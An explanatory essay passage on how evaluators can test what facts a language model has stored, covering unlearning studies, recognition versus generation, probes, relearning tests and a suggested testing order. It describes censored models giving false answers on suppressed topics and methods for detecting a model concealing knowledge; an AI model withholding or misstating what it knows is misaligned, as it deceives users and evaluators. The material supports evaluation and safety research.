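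The wording and format of questions also affect how much forgetting a test finds. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models made many errors on the questions used in the unlearning, but far fewer on rephrased versions. True/false questions showed more forgetting than multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions. On material the models were supposed to keep, performance fell most on fill-in-the-blank questions and least on multiple choice, so unlearning can harm generation in subjects it didn't target while recognition looks fairly intact.

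Direct questions can also miss knowledge that the model can still use. A model might refuse to say where someone was born but correctly name the river that runs through their birthplace. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that, for five unlearning methods, multi-step questions usually recovered more knowledge than single-step ones.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), an unlearned model no longer gave the name of an invented author when asked directly. When the researchers supplied the start of the answer, "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City ... is", the model usually completed it with the right name. This cue only restates the question and, unlike the first token of an answer, contains no part of the name. The result is therefore good evidence that the name was still stored and that unlearning had mostly suppressed the usual way of introducing it.

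### Checking the tests against known cases

Researchers have mostly used these tests on models whose stored knowledge they don't know. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) built models whose stored knowledge was known, by teaching two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the birth cities of invented people. The paper compares three versions of each model. The first learnt all the facts. The second never saw the facts about 48 of the people. The third learnt those facts and then went through unlearning, but only in its upper layers. Kaleem froze the lower layers during unlearning, so they kept whatever they had encoded about the 48 people.

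The ordinary test was a recognition test that took the most probable city on a fixed list as the model's answer. It barely distinguished the models with hidden facts from the one that had never learnt them. The AUROCs, where 0.5 means no difference, were between 0.51 and 0.58, including for reworded questions. This was partly by design, because Kaleem accepted only models that picked the right city at most 15% of the time. But it shows that a model can be close to chance at recognising a fact that some of its layers still encode.

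Three other tests did detect the hidden facts. Kaleem then used them on models that had gone through ordinary unlearning in all layers (NPO) or in several middle ones (RMU). The table gives AUROCs against the model that had never learnt the facts:

| Test | Facts hidden by design | NPO | RMU (Qwen3 only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.81–0.91 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Improvement after relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.69 | 0.82 |
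| Probability of the right city | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

To test relearning, Kaleem trained each model on half of the 48 people and tested it on the other half. One invented person's birth city can't be inferred from another's, so the training couldn't teach the answers being tested. This makes it a better test of stored knowledge than training on papers that may contain the answers.

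Kaleem concludes that, for both methods, probes suggest the facts are gone but relearning suggests they are not. The RMU result supports this well. The NPO result is much weaker evidence, because the two ranges overlap and chance alone could move figures based on 48 people by about 0.1. He also ran the relearning test on only one of the three models that had never learnt the facts, so we don't know how much the result varies between such models.

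In the last row, the unlearned models gave the right city a much lower probability than the model that had never learnt it. Some of this was general damage, since the probability also fell for people none of the models had learnt about. But even in the RMU model, where the effect was smallest, the right answers became about 800 times less probable on top of that damage. A model with no information about a person would not assign an especially low probability to the correct city, so this pattern implies that some trace of the fact remains. Similarly, scoring far below 25% on a four-option test would show knowledge of the answers.

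This test needs only output probabilities and a comparison model that has never seen the facts, but such a model is expensive to train for real subjects. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a decoder to write text from each layer's activations, and concludes that a model can fail every multiple-choice question while its activations still reveal the content. As with other probes, some of that success could come from the decoder's own training, and a similar comparison model would help check this.

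Kaleem's models were tiny by current standards, and every fact was a single token. The same tests may not work as well on a large model's knowledge of virology, which consists of many connected facts learnt from different sources.

### Models that withhold what they know

Some models withhold knowledge because their developers trained them to. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied open models from Chinese developers. These models often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or give false answers. The researchers asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about censored subjects and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model. They chose questions that the models often answered falsely but sometimes correctly, so the models had probably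 stored at least some of the facts.

Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, and the censored model could judge the answer's accuracy nearly as well as the uncensored model could. This is another case of recognition without generation, but here we have good reason to think that training had suppressed the accurate answers.

The results still depended on how the request was worded. When the researchers instead asked the smaller model directly whether it had said anything inaccurate, it answered yes more often after true answers than after false ones. A test that relied on this question would have suggested that the model couldn't distinguish true answers from false ones.

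The judging test may also have been fairly easy. The researchers left out responses with mixed scores, and false answers about censored subjects often sound like official statements, so a model could reject them by their tone without knowing which facts were wrong. A harder test would change one detail in an otherwise accurate answer to see whether the model had stored that detail.

Generation provides more direct evidence. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model originally gave 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on honest answers about subjects unrelated to the censored ones, which couldn't have taught it these facts, it gave 73%. Some of the facts may have been easy to guess, such as that people use candles to commemorate the protests, and longer answers would also mention more facts by luck. But guessing is unlikely to explain most of the increase, so the model had probably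 stored many facts that it had failed to state in ten attempts.

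## Which test supports which claim about stored knowledge?

The smaller Qwen3 model stated far more of the censored facts after fine-tuning on honest answers. It seems natural to say that the model had stored many of them beforehand, but "stored" can make several different claims:

- The model can reproduce the fact in at least one context that doesn't supply it.
- The model scores the right answer above the alternatives.
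- A classifier can read the fact from the model's activations.
- The model relearns the fact faster than it would learn a comparable new one.
- The model can use the fact across tasks, such as reworded questions, reverse questions and simple inferences.

If a model can use a fact across tasks, it can also reproduce that fact in some context. Otherwise, evidence for one claim about stored knowledge often doesn't support another. Allen-Zhu and Li's model could complete a memorised biography but usually couldn't answer questions about the person. In another test, a probe ranked the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. Kaleem's probes found almost nothing in a model that had undergone unlearning, but the model still recovered facts when he trained it on other people's birth cities.

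Even when a definition of knowledge is precise, the test may not check everything it requires. Gekhman and colleagues' definition of full knowledge of a fact requires a model to rank the answers perfectly however the question is worded, but they used only one wording per question to save computation.

None of the five claims requires the stored statement to be true. A model that repeats the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon has stored it, just as it might store the date of a battle. But knowledge is usually thought to require truth as well as storage.

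### Five definitions of knowledge

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. The strictest version of true belief requires a model to be confident of a true proposition and of everything that follows from it, and to believe nothing that contradicts it. A more practical definition requires this only for relevant propositions, and only most of the time. Justified true belief requires confidence in a true proposition and some justification, such as a sound explanation or a training document that states it. A virtue-based definition requires the model to believe the proposition only because it aims at the truth, which nobody yet knows how to test. The fifth definition treats knowledge as basic, so a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank", but Fierro and colleagues know of no research that has found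 such a component in a language model.

They tried some of these definitions on Llama 3 8B, using the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed with the proposition and said that platypuses have hair or fur. But it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which implies that platypuses aren't mammals, so it fails the strict definition. It passes the practical one, because almost no mammals lay eggs, and the justified one, because it gave a correct step-by-step explanation.

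The strict definition seems too demanding here. Many people who know that platypuses are mammals would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning mammals in general. The contradiction matters even less for whether the model has stored the fact, since a model can store two facts without comparing them. The model's "yes" to the original question is weak evidence that it has, because a coin toss would be right half the time. Its explanation is better evidence, since it matched particular features of platypuses to the definition of a mammal.

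Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, and found no agreement on a definition of knowledge. The virtue-based definition had the most support among philosophers, at 62%. Most philosophers (60%) rejected the practical definition, although it is close to how researchers test models. In the same survey, 54% of the philosophers and 31% of the computer scientists said that language models do not currently know things. Readers will therefore interpret a report that a model "knows" a fact in different ways, and evaluators would do better to state the specific claim they are making.

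### Obstacles and coincidences

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. For example, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something, which suggests they understand that things fall. Their poor hand control hides this understanding when they drop their toys.

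Removing an obstacle can also make a failure stronger evidence that an ability is missing. A chimpanzee may be unable to speak English only because it has the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learnt some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which was better evidence that he lacked the capacity for language than a failure to speak would have been. Similarly, a model's failure to state a fact is stronger evidence that it hasn't stored the fact if it also fails when given clearer wording, worked examples and time to reason.

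Firestone gives another example. Some image-recognition networks label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". People would never call it that unprompted, but when they had to choose between "crossword puzzle" and labels such as "bagel" or "starfish", they agreed with the network more often than chance. They were picking the best available label, not reporting that they saw a crossword. A language model that picks the right date from a list may also have found only the least implausible option.

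A right answer can also be a coincidence. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". By trying, they mean only that the task is the best explanation of the model's output. In one of their examples, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the correct answer without adding the numbers.

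Harding and Sharadin suggest testing such cases by checking whether the answer changes when we change something relevant in the question and stays the same when we change something irrelevant. If we replace 23 with 24, the model that follows the instruction will still output 57. To test for a stored fact, we could ask about Madeira instead of the Azores, and then reword the original question. If a model answers "1427" for every Atlantic island, that answer isn't evidence that it stored anything about the Azores.

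Their account needs some adjustment for stored facts. They look for any set of conditions in which the model succeeds reliably, but those conditions can't include a prompt that contains the answer, or every competent model would count as having stored every fact. They also treat success from memorised test answers as a coincidence, since someone who has memorised which vases in a test are forgeries can't necessarily detect other forgeries. With facts, a memorised answer is what we are looking for, though success from memorising that the answer to question 12 is "C" would still be a coincidence.

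### What each test can show

Apart from the domain label, the tests in this table concern single facts.

| Test | What success shows | What failure shows | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain label | The model has some feature that separates this domain from the others in the test | It lacks such a feature, or doesn't understand the labels | A single telltale word |
| Multiple choice | It can tell the answer from these distractors | Fairly good evidence against storage, if the options are fair | Elimination and cues in the options |
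| Likelihood ranking | It gives the answer a higher probability than these alternatives | It prefers another candidate after this wording | Common or short answers score higher |
| Cloze test | It can produce the answer in this context | This context isn't enough | Inference from the passage |
| Cued answer | It can finish the answer from this cue | The cue is too weak, or there is nothing to retrieve | The cue gives away part of the answer |
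| Repeated sampling | The answer is within reach of this question | The answer has a very low probability here | Luck over many attempts |
| Open answer | Storage, if the answer is specific and hard to guess | Very little | Inference, or a vague question |
| Activation probe | The activations separate right answers from wrong ones | This probe found nothing at this layer | The probe follows familiarity or the model's opinion |
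| Further training | Some trace remained, if the training couldn't have taught the answer | The trace is gone or hard to recover | The training teaches the answer afresh |

A single correct answer among many samples is easy to over-interpret without a baseline. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that picks every token at random and would still, given enough attempts, answer any question correctly. Wen and colleagues provide a baseline. Ten samples recovered 31.4% of the questions that their pruned model had failed under greedy decoding, but also 19.5% of those that the intact model had failed. Sampling therefore recovers a fair number of failures even without pruning, and only the difference between the two rates suggests that answers the pruned model misses are unusually easy to recover.

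In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), further training recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning. This result covers cases where the models had learned the facts in their original training and unlearning had left their other abilities mostly intact.

### Why a right answer counts for more than a wrong one

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model has stored a date. If it has, it will state the date 60% of the time when we ask an open question. If it hasn't, it will guess the date one time in 1,000. With four options, it will choose correctly 95% of the time if it has stored the date and 25% if it hasn't. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the date is stored after each result:

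| Test | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 99.8% | 29% |
| Four options | 79% | 6% |

A right answer to the open question is almost conclusive evidence that the model has stored the date, because a model that hasn't would very rarely answer correctly. A wrong answer leaves a 29% chance that the date is stored, because even a model that has stored it will often fail. On the multiple-choice question, a right answer is only moderate evidence of storage, but a wrong one is stronger evidence against it than a wrong answer to the open question.

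These figures depend on the assumptions. If a model that hasn't stored the date can still rule out two of the distractors, a right choice raises the probability that the date is stored to only 66%. A model that has stored the date can also choose wrongly if the distractors are unusually plausible, or if unlearning has lowered the probability of the right answer, as it did in Kaleem's models.

A correct open answer is stronger evidence of stored knowledge when it is harder to guess, and "1427" is much harder to guess than "the 15th century". It is weaker evidence when the model has had many attempts. A model that hasn't stored the date, but has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing it each time, has about a 63% chance of giving it at least once in 1,000 samples.

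### Two hundred questions in both formats

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 200 invented questions, each once with four options and once without, and gets these results:

| | Right without options | Wrong without options |
|---|---|---|
| Right with options | 90 | 60 |
| Wrong with options | 6 | 44 |

The model recognises 150 answers (75%) and generates 96 (48%), a raw gap of 27 points. The usual correction for guessing lowers recognition to 66.7% and the gap to 18.7 points.

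To count the questions whose answers the model can recognise but not generate, the evaluator has to compare the two results for each question. Totals of 75% for recognition and 48% for generation are consistent with anywhere from 54 to 104 such questions, depending on how many answers the model can generate but not recognise.

The pairs also let us estimate how many of the 60 recognition-only items were lucky guesses. A model guessing blindly among four options will be right once for every three times it is wrong. Since it got 44 questions wrong in both formats, we would expect about 15 of the 60 to be lucky guesses, which leaves about 45 that guessing doesn't explain. Likewise, the six generation-only items suggest that two of the 90 questions it got right in both formats were recognised by luck. Those two plus the six make about eight answers that it generated without recognising them.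 Subtracting 8 from 45 leaves about 37 questions, which is the corrected gap of 18.7 points.

Random variation alone could easily move the estimate of 45 by 13 in either direction. The estimate also falls quickly if the model can eliminate some distractors. If the model could always rule out two, it would make one lucky guess for every wrong one, and the estimate would drop to 16 of the 60 items.

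*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), which tests whether models can match academic papers to their authors, reports a "residual recognition rate", the share of answers a model fails to recall but then picks correctly from a list of options. In our example it is 60 out of 104, or 58%, compared with 25% for guessing. The rate depends on the wrong options. In the paper's test, each wrong option is a list of researchers picked at random from the same field. When a paper has several authors, a model could choose the real list because those people often publish together, without linking them to that paper. Using author lists from similar papers as the wrong options would make the test harder.

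Real results are rarely as clear as the invented ones. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) tested five commercial models on questions about long recordings, using both multiple-choice and open versions. The models passed both versions in 21% of cases, only multiple choice in 19%, only the open question in 6%, and neither in 15%. In the other 39%, the open answer was partly right, so the size of each group depends heavily on how correct an open answer must be to pass. These questions test listening rather than stored facts, but one shows how answer options can mislead models. All five gave the right answer in their own words, and four of them then chose a more dramatic wrong option.

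Even an accurate count of recognition-only items doesn't measure how many facts are stored. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of video models, does not infer memorisation from the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores alone, because choosing is easier than answering and the two formats need different grading. The roughly 45 remaining items are good candidates for access failures, but each needs further testing.

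### An order of testing with outputs only

An evaluator who can only prompt a model and read its answers should start with the test where success is the strongest evidence of stored knowledge, then examine the failures.

1. **Isolate the model.** Switch off web search. Harding and Sharadin point out that a chatbot may call a retrieval system without showing it to the user, and such an answer reveals nothing about the weights. Check that every question has one specific answer.
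2. **Ask open questions.** Use at least two wordings and several attempts, with reasoning switched off if possible. Add questions about similar subjects to see whether the answer changes when it should. If the model usually gives a specific answer that is hard to guess, there is little need to test that fact further for storage.
3. **Help with the failures.** Allow reasoning, then try a worked example, the reverse question or a passage that leads up to the answer. Use similar passages about invented people to estimate how often the model can infer an answer from the context.
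4. **Test recognition.** Use the model's own wrong answers as distractors, and put the right answer in each position once to catch lucky guesses. Also show the options without the question, and ask the model to accept or reject each answer separately.
5. **Find a comparison model.** It should never have seen the material. An older model may do if its training ended before the events in question, though it may also be worse at reading options. If it scored 40% on the same test, a better estimate of guessing would be 40% instead of 25%, and about 31 of the 60 recognition-only items would remain.

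This doesn't have to be very expensive. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of running their whole benchmark on a leading model at about $500, and fewer attempts would cost less.

After testing, the evaluator should sort the facts into those the model produces unaided, those it produces only with help, those it only recognises, and those for which no test found evidence of knowledge. The last group may still include facts that the model has stored, including any it is withholding.

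### An order of testing with the weights

Open questions are still worth asking when the evaluator has access to the weights, because a specific answer is the clearest evidence and is easy to collect. The evaluator can then examine the weights for the facts that the model failed to state.

The next step is to measure how probable the model finds the right answer compared with a long list of plausible alternatives, using several wordings. The results are then compared with those of a model trained without the material, ideally one that has the same size and design and was otherwise trained identically. If the tested model gives the right answers a much higher probability than the comparison model does, it has probably stored something about them. A much lower probability can also be a trace of the material, as it was after unlearning.

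Probes should come after this because their results are easier to misread. The evaluator should train them on facts other than those being tested, include wrong answers that are as real and familiar as the right one, and repeat the test with the question removed. The comparison model needs its own probe, trained in the same way. If that probe does equally well, the result doesn't show that the tested model retains anything from the material.

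Activations may also help when a model seems to be withholding an answer. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) samples possible answers from the model, has it process each one, and uses its activations to measure how strongly it recognises each. Strong recognition of one answer suggests the model is concealing an answer, while weak recognition of them all suggests it doesn't know. The method can't find a right answer that never appears among the samples.

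Further training should come last, on a copy of the model, because it changes the weights. As in Kaleem's relearning test, the evaluator trains the model on half of a set of unrelated facts and tests it on the other half, and does the same with the comparison model. If the model under test improves more than the comparison model on the untrained half, it probably had some trace of those facts already. Several comparison models would be better than one.

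If the model under test does no better than the comparison models on any of these tests, the evaluator has good evidence, but not proof, that little of the knowledge remains, because a different prompt, probe or training method might still reveal some. The evaluator can strengthen this evidence by checking that the same tests detect facts deliberately hidden in a model.
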